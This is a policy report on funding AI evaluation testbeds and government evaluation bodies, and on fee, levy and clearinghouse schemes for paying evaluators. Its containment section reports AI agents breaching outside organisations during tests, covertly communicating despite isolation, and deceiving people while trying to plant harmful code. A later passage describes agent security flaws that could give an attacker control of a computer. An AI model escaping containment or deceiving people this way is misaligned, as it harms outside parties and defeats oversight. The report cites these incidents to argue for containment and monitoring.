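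$$B_{t+1} = (1-\delta)B_t + A.$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of validity lost in each period, and $A$ is the validity added through renewal. In the model, publishing live test items increases $\delta$, because developers can train on them. Publishing procedures increases $A$, because outsiders can hold the organisation to account. Independence from the companies under test also increases $A$.

If the yearly loss rate $\delta$ and the yearly renewal $A$ stay constant, validity settles at $A/\delta$. For example, if renewal adds 20 points a year and the yearly loss is 20%, validity settles at 100 points. If publishing the items raises the loss to 40%, validity settles at 50, and the operator would have to double renewal to 40 points a year to get back to 100.

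Esposito and Zhang assume these effects without measuring them. Their model also leaves out an important benefit of open items, which is that outsiders can find faults in them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for example, because it could inspect them. A secret test with equally bad tasks might stay in use for years. Keeping items secret therefore makes sense only if the operator also pays for independent checks.

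Esposito and Zhang propose that the operator keep the live items secret but publish who governs the test, how it selects experts, how they produce the items, how it checks for contamination and when it retires items. A funder can write these requirements into a grant or contract. For an agentic test, the funder should also treat recordings of the agent's work as live items, since they can reveal the task and its solution.

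Truong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, partly from economic theory. In a model they cite from Ederer and colleagues (2018), the evaluator announces that it will use one of two sets of weights but doesn't say which. A company that dislikes risk then spreads its effort over several abilities instead of training for one. A shared testbed could apply this idea by drawing different tasks from a large pool for each round, which would also broaden what it measures.

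CAISI already uses held-out items. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. The questions cover knowledge with both useful and harmful applications. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Outsiders can't check whether it missed the rest because it lacked the knowledge or because the questions were flawed. This matters more because Scale AI has commercial ties to developers.

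Several measures can recover part of the lost reproducibility. An operator can release items when it retires them, much as TREC did after each round. It can also publish a sample of tasks built the same way as the secret ones. A model that does much better on the public sample than on the secret tasks may have trained on that sample. The operator can let outside researchers inspect the tasks and repeat runs inside the testbed, under a confidentiality agreement. Before testing, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the items to prove later that nobody has changed them. Because these measures still don't let any researcher rerun the test at will, neither the operator nor the developers should control which outside researchers get access.

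Held-out items are safest when the developer brings its model to the testbed, as in AITE. If the evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, the operator needs an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on them, and still has to plan for leaks. However, some developers may refuse to hand over their most valuable models, so a very secure testbed could end up not testing the systems that matter most.

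### Keeping agents inside the test

If a testbed is poorly isolated, an agent with tools can do harm outside it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the case and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

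Public evaluators have had similar problems. *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes UK AISI tests in which an agent deceived real people and tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The project's human reviewers stopped it. The institute had not told the agent to do this, but had given it open internet access with the usual safeguards switched off, a setup the institute described as routine. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use of their models. That is a fair point about the risk to ordinary customers, but it doesn't reduce the evaluator's responsibility for the conditions it chose.

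A funder should make containment a condition of the contract. Before the first run, someone other than the builder should check that the agent can't reach outside systems. During runs, staff need to monitor the agent and be able to stop it immediately. The operator also needs a plan for warning anyone affected. Monitoring matters as much as the initial setup, since the Anthropic breaches began about three months before the company disclosed them.

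Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic, because an agent in ordinary use may have access to the whole internet. Simulated websites like those in OSWorld 2.0 recover some of that realism at extra cost. If a test requires real internet access, the operator should have to justify that access separately and limit what the agent can do with it.

The budget should also cover liability. If an operator expects one serious incident every 20 years, at a cost of $10m in damages and repairs, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, half the amount for staff and security in the worked budget. These figures are illustrative, but a small university or non-profit could not absorb a $10m loss. The contract should state whether the funder, the operator or the developer pays, especially when several organisations use the same testbed.

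Demand for contained environments is likely to grow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after the breaches. A secure shared range could spare some evaluators from building their own. But a flaw in its isolation would affect every test on it, so the operator should be able to shut down one user's environment even if others are compromised.

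### Signs of failure

A shortage of outside users is the earliest sign of trouble at a facility meant to be open. AITE should have several external datasets and models after its first full year. If it still lists mainly its own examples, NIST should find out why. The entry rules may be too burdensome, or developers may see no benefit in a public score. Repeated use is stronger evidence of demand than free downloads, since downloading software takes almost no effort.

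Another sign is that tasks stay in use after they stop separating good systems from weak ones. A funder can set aside money for renewal from the start and require the operator to report how old its tasks are and how many it has replaced. It can also review each part of a facility separately. In the TREC survey, 62 of the 93 respondents had used the web search track, and 74% of those users rated it very important. Only 25 had used the spam track, and 16% of them rated it very important. Figures like these can help an operator decide which tests to retire, though a test with few users may still be essential to one regulator.

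A facility can also be busy and up to date while nobody acts on its results. TREC had visible effects. Of the 93 respondents, 13 had cited its papers in patent filings, and the search engine Inktomi started from a formula in a TREC paper. The people running a testbed for AI agents should be able to name comparable cases, such as a purchase an agency cancelled, a safeguard a developer changed or a warning a regulator issued. If they can't name any after two or three years, the funder should ask the intended users what they would need to know and redesign the tests before paying for another round.

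## Paying for a government evaluation body

A testbed that stays useful for years needs permanent staff. Governments usually pay for these staff through an appropriation, money that a legislature assigns to a public body for a budget period. The conditions attached to that money matter as much as the amount, because they affect whom the body can hire, what it can pay them, how much computing power it can buy and whether it can plan beyond the current year.

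### How the money reaches the evaluators

In the United States, Congress can pass an authorising law that creates a body, defines its duties and names a sum that Congress may later spend on it. The money comes from a separate appropriations act, usually for a single fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. The appropriations committees add an explanatory statement with instructions to agencies on how to divide the money.

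CAISI has never had an authorising law of its own. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name and mission, as MeriTalk reports. It is part of NIST, which funds it from the same account as the agency's laboratories.

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55m on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10m to expand the work through CAISI, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10m and still comply. Congress also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

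In the United Kingdom, Parliament votes money each year for whole departments. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which sets the institute's share within the government's multi-year spending plans. Ministers created the institute without an Act of Parliament, which let them start quickly but also means a later government could close it without one.

Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of June 2026 that keeps this approach. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but they don't need a licence to release it. Voluntary access also creates a financial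 risk. UK AISI still had to pay its staff when it missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### The British and American bodies compared

The British government announced an initial £100m in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute that November. In the policy paper that launched the institute, the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This is a political promise, but it covers a much longer period than an American appropriation.

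CAISI receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. This puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80m. The difference somewhat exaggerates the gap in testing capacity, because UK AISI also gives research grants to outsiders and CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST for some expertise.

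| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Executive decision, with an authorising bill in Congress |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80m | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | 34 more AI posts requested for its NIST programme in fiscal 2027 |
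| Pay | Civil-service salary plus a technical allowance | Federal pay rules, with exceptions for up to 15 experts under the bill |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### What they have published and changed

CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Dividing its yearly $10m by 40 gives a poor estimate of the cost per evaluation ($250,000), because the count covers more than one year's work and includes both small and large tests.

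Only a few of these evaluations are public. In one, published in September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind leading American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research.

UK AISI has published more. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In December 2025, it published a report on trends in AI capabilities that drew on its tests of more than 30 models. It also publishes research papers and its Inspect software.

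The best public evidence that government testing has changed a product comes from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser and other tools on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack that government testers found.

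These accounts are more useful to a funder than a count of evaluations because they describe particular flaws and what the company did about them. But companies have a reason to present themselves as cooperative, and a private security firm might have found the same flaws. The accounts concern safeguards, and neither company said that a government test had made it cancel or delay a release. If that has happened in private, the public has no way to credit the evaluators for it.

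### The bill to make CAISI permanent

In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up a bill to give the centre a legal basis. The 16 June draft of the committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test advanced American models under voluntary agreements, in classified and unclassified settings, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear threats. It would also evaluate models from foreign adversaries, compare American and foreign capabilities, and help NIST develop voluntary standards.

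The draft gives the centre no power to regulate. It would also bar every level of government from using information that a developer shares with the centre to regulate the related activity. This makes it safer for companies to cooperate, but a regulator couldn't act directly on what the centre learned from them.

The draft bill would make the centre more secure but not permanent. It authorises $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120m in total, but the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, that basis would expire in December 2031, at least nine months before the end of the last authorised budget year.

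Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20m "insufficient" for the centre's duties, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment for $100m a year but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also favoured more than $20m but wanted to settle the figure later. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none, after adopting a substitute text with what it describes as conforming and technical changes.

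The committee approved the bill unanimously, but by 17 September none of the AI bills it had approved had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them with other AI measures for a possible vote in December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

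### The fiscal 2027 budget

The Trump administration asked for more money for CAISI than the authorising bill would allow. The House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a $16.053m increase that would bring CAISI's total to $27m. About $11m of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5m would pay for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also fund 34 new posts in the NIST programme that contains CAISI. The increase comes to about $472,000 per post, which should cover computing power and contractors as well as salaries.

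The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847.1m to $853.9m. The cut is less drastic than it looks, because $663.2m of it comes from one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026. Another $175m comes from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers. The remaining cuts total about $155m. If those fell on NIST's shared services or laboratories, CAISI could get less support from the rest of the agency even as its own funding rose.

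In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May on a party-line vote, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The bill would give NIST about $850m, $4m less than the administration requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

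The Senate Appropriations Committee would give NIST $1.1bn. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among the fields the money should support but gives no figure for CAISI. The NIST total isn't enough to determine CAISI's budget, since the fiscal 2026 ceiling appeared only in the detailed instructions. On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate bill was still a draft for committee debate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

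The worked budget gives a rough idea of what these sums could buy. In it, a suite of 50 long tasks costs about $2.9m a year to maintain and run after the first year.

| Yearly budget | Origin of the figure | Suites it could sustain |
|---:|---|---:|
| $10m | CAISI's ceiling in fiscal 2026 | 3 |
| $20m | Authorising bill | 6 |
| $27m | Administration's request | 9 |
| $80m | UK AISI, from AP's comparison | 27 |
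| $100m | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 34 |

These numbers are too high for a real institute, which also has to write standards, advise ministers and investigate new risks. But they support Obernolte's complaint. A centre with $10m could maintain one suite each for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and would have little left for anything else.

### Canada, Singapore and Kenya

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years, an average of C$10m a year. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, which supports academic researchers, and part through the government's National Research Council. This lets Canada use existing laboratories and universities instead of hiring a large new staff, but it also means that no single team controls all the work.

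Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had set up in 2022 with S$50m. That money was also for research on privacy and other kinds of trustworthy technology. In 2025 Singapore and the United Kingdom together led an international exercise on testing AI agents, so a country can apparently take a leading part without spending as much as the British do.

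Kenya's institute took part in the same exercise with much less control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. They are also credited as co-authors. But the published records do not show Kenya running any models. In all three joint exercises the international network of institutes has published, the lead institutes also ran the models.

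Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that they examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The study relies on public documents and a small sample, so it could have missed unrecorded model runs. It also can't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. Still, it gives funders good reason to ask who will be able to run a test next year, as well as who helped write it.

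### Project grants and permanent teams

Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that can continue the work. They treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls while the grant lasts. Free computing credits give less control, because the provider can withdraw them.

A project grant can therefore pay for a good test and still fail to pay for an evaluator. When the money ends, the team may leave, and nobody will test the next model or check whether a developer has fixed the last fault. Even during the grant, some time goes on recruitment at the start and job-hunting at the end. If a grant lasts $T$ years, and the team loses $s$ years to setting up and $e$ years to people leaving, the share of the period with a full team is

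$$\frac{T-s-e}{T}.$$

Assuming a team is not fully staffed for the first and last six months of a grant, it is fully staffed for 50% of a two-year grant and 80% of a five-year grant. Whatever the actual number of months, a fixed loss takes up a larger share of a shorter grant.

Project money is still the better choice for some work. A university that builds one office-task suite doesn't need a permanent institute, and a funder who pays by the project can stop if the results are poor, whereas a permanent team can keep maintaining tests that nobody uses. The case for permanent funding is strongest when the same people have to repeat a test on each new model, keep its tasks secret and remember how earlier systems behaved.

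### Slow hiring and low pay

Critics of government evaluation doubt that a public body can hire the people it needs. Civil-service recruitment is slow, and AI companies can pay much more. If the body hires only people the companies would reject, its tests may miss the most serious problems.

The British experience is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of this objection. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff within two years of its launch. In 2025 it advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000, more than half of which was an allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. That was well below what a leading AI company might pay a senior researcher, but UK AISI's growth shows that a government can hire a sizeable team if it changes its pay rules and offers work that people can't do elsewhere.

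The American bill would allow similar exceptions. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. At 2,000 hours a year, that is close to the $150 an hour in the worked budget. Fifteen such experts would cost at most about $4.5m in basic pay, less than a quarter of the authorised $20m, so the cap of 15 could restrict hiring more than the budget does. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

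Keeping specialists is also harder than hiring them. ABC News reports departures from CAISI, but they came during a period of unstable leadership, so it's unclear how much low pay contributed. A funder should track how long specialists stay and where they go next, because high turnover would be expensive even if the team were well paid.

Contractors can fill some gaps, as they have for UK AISI's cyber ranges, but not all of them. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He was promoting a bill that would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to review them and could extend that by another 30. A developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a shortage of staff would directly weaken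 the law.

### Depending on each year's budget

An institute that depends on annual appropriations can't be sure of its money even when politicians support it. Congressional negotiators released the fiscal 2026 deal in January 2026, more than three months into the budget year. They rejected cuts to NIST that the White House had sought, according to MeriTalk. For 2027, the House and Senate versions differ by about $250m for NIST. A manager who doesn't know which version Congress will adopt may hesitate to hire someone or commission a test that takes nine months to build.

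So far CAISI has suffered more from uncertainty than from cuts, at least in its headline budget. The administration wants to increase its funding, and the 2026 deal bars agencies from cutting more than 5% of an approved programme's staff or funding without asking Congress. That protection is weaker for CAISI because its $10m was only a ceiling.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty without giving up control by letting the centre spend some of its money over several years. It already does this elsewhere. The Senate draft for 2027 would let the International Trade Administration keep $102m of its $590m available until September 2028. With a similar arrangement, CAISI could sign a longer contract for a cyber range or keep a reserve for renewing its tasks.

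A reserve would also help with the unpredictable price of model runs. In the worked budget, spending would rise by about $0.9m, or 28%, if all six models cost as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. The draft spending bill would require agencies to tell the appropriators immediately about programme cost overruns above 10%, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. An evaluator with a fixed budget might respond to higher prices by running fewer tests on the most capable models, which usually most need testing.

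Annual budgets do give legislators a regular chance to ask what an institute has achieved and to stop paying for work that nobody uses. The House draft would support this by requiring a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and performance measures, including any staffing gaps. Multi-year funding works best with such a report, because the institute can plan ahead while legislators still see what they are paying for.

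### Helping companies to sell

The last objection is that taxpayers may be paying for tests that mainly help AI companies. The administration made this easier to believe when it told Congress that the extra money for CAISI would speed up innovation, promote the global adoption of American AI and support the country's "marketplace dominance". ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may welcome free security testing and a government report that makes its product look safer than a Chinese rival's.

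The ChatGPT Agent flaws show why it is hard to separate the benefits to a developer from the benefits to its customers. OpenAI received useful security work that it could have bought, but its customers were also safer once it had fixed the flaws. Public funding is easier to defend for tests of foreign models such as Kimi K3, because the models' developers are hard to charge.

Mixed cases depend on whether anyone outside the company would act on the result. If CAISI finds that a model could help attackers, the government can warn hospitals and banks or prepare its own defences, regardless of how the finding affects sales. Leaving routine quality checks to the companies would give a public institute fewer tests to run, but CAISI's current budget could support only a few demanding tests anyway.

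## Raising money from developers and donors

When a legislature gives an evaluation body less than it needs, the rest has to come from AI developers or donors. A developer can hire an evaluator directly, and a donor can make a grant. Several payers can also contribute to a pooled fund, which distributes the money so that no payer chooses its own evaluator. Developers may pay into such a fund through a voluntary fee or a levy required by law.

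The table shows the usual form of each arrangement, although contracts and laws can change the details.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who owns the result | If a payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The tested developer | The developer | Usually the developer, under the contract | The evaluator loses the income and often its access to the model |
| Grant | A donor | The donor, by choosing whom to fund | Usually the evaluator | The evaluator finds another donor or shrinks |
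| Pooled fund | Several developers, sometimes with donors | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules | The fund shrinks, or the others pay more |
| Voluntary fee | Developers that opt in | A central body | Depends on the body's rules | The developer escapes both the fee and the test |
| Levy | Every developer the law covers | A public body, or a fund that it oversees | Set by law | A developer can leave only by ceasing to be covered |

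### When the tested company pays

Having developers pay evaluators directly is the quickest arrangement to set up because it needs no new institution. But an evaluator that wants more work has to please the company it tests. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which expects AI providers to be reluctant to retain truly rigorous auditors.

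Letting companies pay their own evaluators has already caused problems in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. The government had formally designated these agencies, so official approval of an evaluator does little good if the company being tested can still switch to a more lenient one.

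*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also cites research on financial auditing that has found a systematic bias towards results that suit management.

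Small evaluators are especially vulnerable to losing a developer's funding. If an evaluator earns $5m a year and $2m of it comes from one developer, a harsh report on that developer could cost the evaluator 40% of its income, while the developer would only have to find another evaluator.

### What donors can and can't pay for

Donors can pay for tests that no developer would buy, and the evaluator can usually publish its findings. Philanthropy has been especially important for agent benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's $22.7m grant to Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath Erdős, is more than double the maximum CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only a small set of recurring funders, so an evaluator that loses one may struggle to replace it.

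Even a well-connected organisation can struggle to raise enough. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits of AI developers. At its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5m of the $13m it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Donors can also have an interest in the work they fund. AVERI's include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage expects insurers to create much of the demand for audits, so the AI Underwriting Company could gain from AVERI's success, though that doesn't make AVERI's arguments wrong.

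Leicht sees a political weakness in donor funding, because the donors behind many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then say that donors are paying one organisation to create work for another. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary companies that stay out of the policy debate and are hired by government institutes and civil society groups. He acknowledges that this also has risks. Dan Hendrycks was involved both in drafting a California AI safety bill and in the evaluation company Gray Swan. This arguably reduced political support for the bill before he resolved the overlap.

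Donors also can't make a developer cooperate. They can pay for a cyber range, but the developer still decides whether the evaluator may test an unreleased model on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps somewhat. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the code says developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing.

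Free access to models saves only the cost of running them, which is under 10% of the worked budget's first-year cost, or nearly 30% if all six models cost as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. The budget must still cover the tasks, the human baselines and the staff.

### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026 a US policy research group proposed a way to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, makes four recommendations:

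- Congress should create a federal clearinghouse, giving the government direct oversight of the firms that audit AI systems.
- Auditors should have to pass a formal accreditation process with clear minimum standards.
- An opt-in fee on the industry should provide lasting funding, including for auditors that are new to the market.
- The clearinghouse should assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

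Under this system, an auditing firm would first earn accreditation. A developer that opted in would pay its fee to the clearinghouse, which would choose an accredited firm to do the audit. The auditor would depend on the clearinghouse for its next assignment, and a developer that disliked a finding couldn't simply hire another firm.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the auditing partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, with power over which firms get accreditation and work. An administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure it instead of each auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that a body that approves evaluators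 need not be governmental, and gives the example of ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees.

Fourteen months earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had published a plan for a similar fund in Tech Policy Press. Leading developers would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10m to $50m for companies spending $19bn to $100bn.

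| | Clearinghouse | Assessment fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Opt-in industry fee | Company contributions linked to capital spending, plus donations |
| Operator | A federal body | An independent non-profit |
| Choice of evaluator | The clearinghouse assigns accredited auditors | The fund selects assessors and rotates them after a set period |
| Accreditation | Built in from the start | Eligibility rules first, formal accreditation later |
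| First step | An act of Congress | Money from the Frontier Model Forum and its members |

The assessment fund could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. Competitors that pool money may run into antitrust trouble, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began similarly, with the independent Meridian Institute running it. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference. They don't say who would own the assessment reports, though, and choosing evaluators neutrally is much less useful if the developer can keep the findings private.

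Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that rents its computing power spends much less on capital than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models are equally capable. The clearinghouse's fee would need a fair basis too, but Congress could set and revise it.

*Key Institutional Considerations* goes further than either plan by proposing compulsory payment. Its fund administrator would invite bids from approved evaluators, check their technical quality and security before comparing prices, and pay them as they reached agreed milestones. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for replication and retesting that neither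 the payers nor the original evaluator could block.

These rules would prevent many of the abuses seen in credit ratings, but they would require several institutions that don't exist yet. The paper's authors work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from the new demand.

### Whether an opt-in fee would last

The main weakness of an opt-in fee is free-riding. If independent audits make the public trust AI more, every developer benefits, including those that don't pay.

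Suppose five developers share an $80m budget equally, so that each pays $16m. If one leaves and the others make up the difference, it saves $16m and still enjoys the greater public trust. It will therefore stay only if membership brings it at least $16m in benefits that non-members don't get. With a budget $F$, $n$ equal members and a private benefit $p$ for each, the condition is

$$p \geq \frac{F}{n}.$$

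The fund can also collapse after a single departure because it has so few possible members. If membership is worth $18m to each developer, all five will stay at a fee of $16m. But if one leaves for some other reason, the fee for the remaining four rises to $20m, and each of them would be better off leaving too.

Reducing the budget when a member leaves would help, though probably not enough. Suppose each dollar of testing gives each of the five developers 30 cents' worth of public trust. Together they gain $1.50 for every dollar spent, but the developer that pays gets back only 30 cents. It would need another $11.2m in private benefits to justify a $16m fee.

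Membership could benefit companies. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, expects companies to opt in for a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Large customers and insurers could also refuse to deal with companies that haven't had an audit.

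An older inspection system shows why such benefits matter. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. It inspected and insured its members' boilers, which gave factory owners a reason to join beyond a general improvement in boiler safety.

A voluntary fee could pay for a developer's own audit if customers, insurers or courts value the result. It is much less likely to pay for shared task suites, research into new methods or help for new auditors, because developers that don't pay the fee would benefit from those too. The developers that most need an audit may also be the ones that don't pay. A funder could start with a voluntary fee, but should have another source of money for the shared work.

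### Accounting fees and drug-review fees

The United States already has two compulsory fees that support similar work. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Williams describes it as a private non-profit created by the government and given extensive powers. Its 2025 budget was about $400m, mostly from listed companies, with a smaller share from securities dealers.

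The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the PCAOB's budget, and listed companies split their part of the bill roughly in proportion to their market value. If one company leaves the stock market, thousands of others cover its share, so each pays only slightly more.

Drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3m for an application that included clinical data, more than the first-year budget in the worked example. It also charged about $404,000 a year for each approved product covered by the programme. These yearly charges provide roughly 80% of the fee income, so the FDA can keep its reviewers even when few applications arrive. Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if its ordinary public funding stays above a set level, which stops the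 fees from replacing tax money.

The PCAOB and FDA fee systems separate the payer from some decisions, though less than AI reformers sometimes suggest. The PCAOB's fee funds the inspection and discipline of auditors, but listed companies still choose their own audit firms and pay them directly. Drug companies likewise run and pay for their own clinical trials, and FDA staff review the results. Neither fee funds a neutral body to assign private testers, which is the most distinctive part of the clearinghouse proposal.

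Better evidence for neutral assignment comes from an experiment on polluting firms in India by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. It assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment introduced these changes together, it doesn't show how much the pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. An AI fund that copied only the payment system might have a much weaker effect.

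The evidence on the PCAOB is less clear. PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests* claims that the board's activities have improved audits, but the board is assessing its own work. Peirce (2024), then an SEC commissioner, criticised the board for rushing out new standards without enough public input or economic analysis. She also worried that a few firms dominate the audit market, that the profession attracts few recruits and that experienced auditors are leaving. Strict accreditation could worsen similar problems in AI, which already has only a handful of specialised evaluators.

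The main concern about drug fees is industry influence over the rules. A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides and can't choose its reviewer, which protects individual decisions. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its review-time goals with the industry. An AI levy that needed regular renewal would give developers similar leverage over evaluators' deadlines and methods.

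AI also differs from accounting and drug regulation in other ways. Accountants work to detailed, established standards, while AI evaluators have few agreed ones. A drug's ingredients normally stay the same after approval, but leading AI developers release new models about every two months. A drug manufacturer can't avoid the FDA's fee and still sell its product, because the FDA can keep unapproved drugs off the market. American AI developers don't need government approval to release a model.

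Regulators could still borrow parts of the accounting system. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* reports proposals for AI audit oversight boards that would train auditors, check their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. These tasks don't require a settled method for every test.

### What a levy would cost

A levy could raise a useful sum from a tiny share of developers' revenue. Suppose the government wanted $80m a year, roughly UK AISI's budget, from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40bn. Reuters reported the same month, citing one source, that Anthropic's had topped $65bn by the end of July. In billions of dollars, the rate would be

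$$\frac{0.08}{40 + 65} \approx 0.00076,$$

or about 0.08% of revenue. OpenAI would pay about $30m and Anthropic about $50m.

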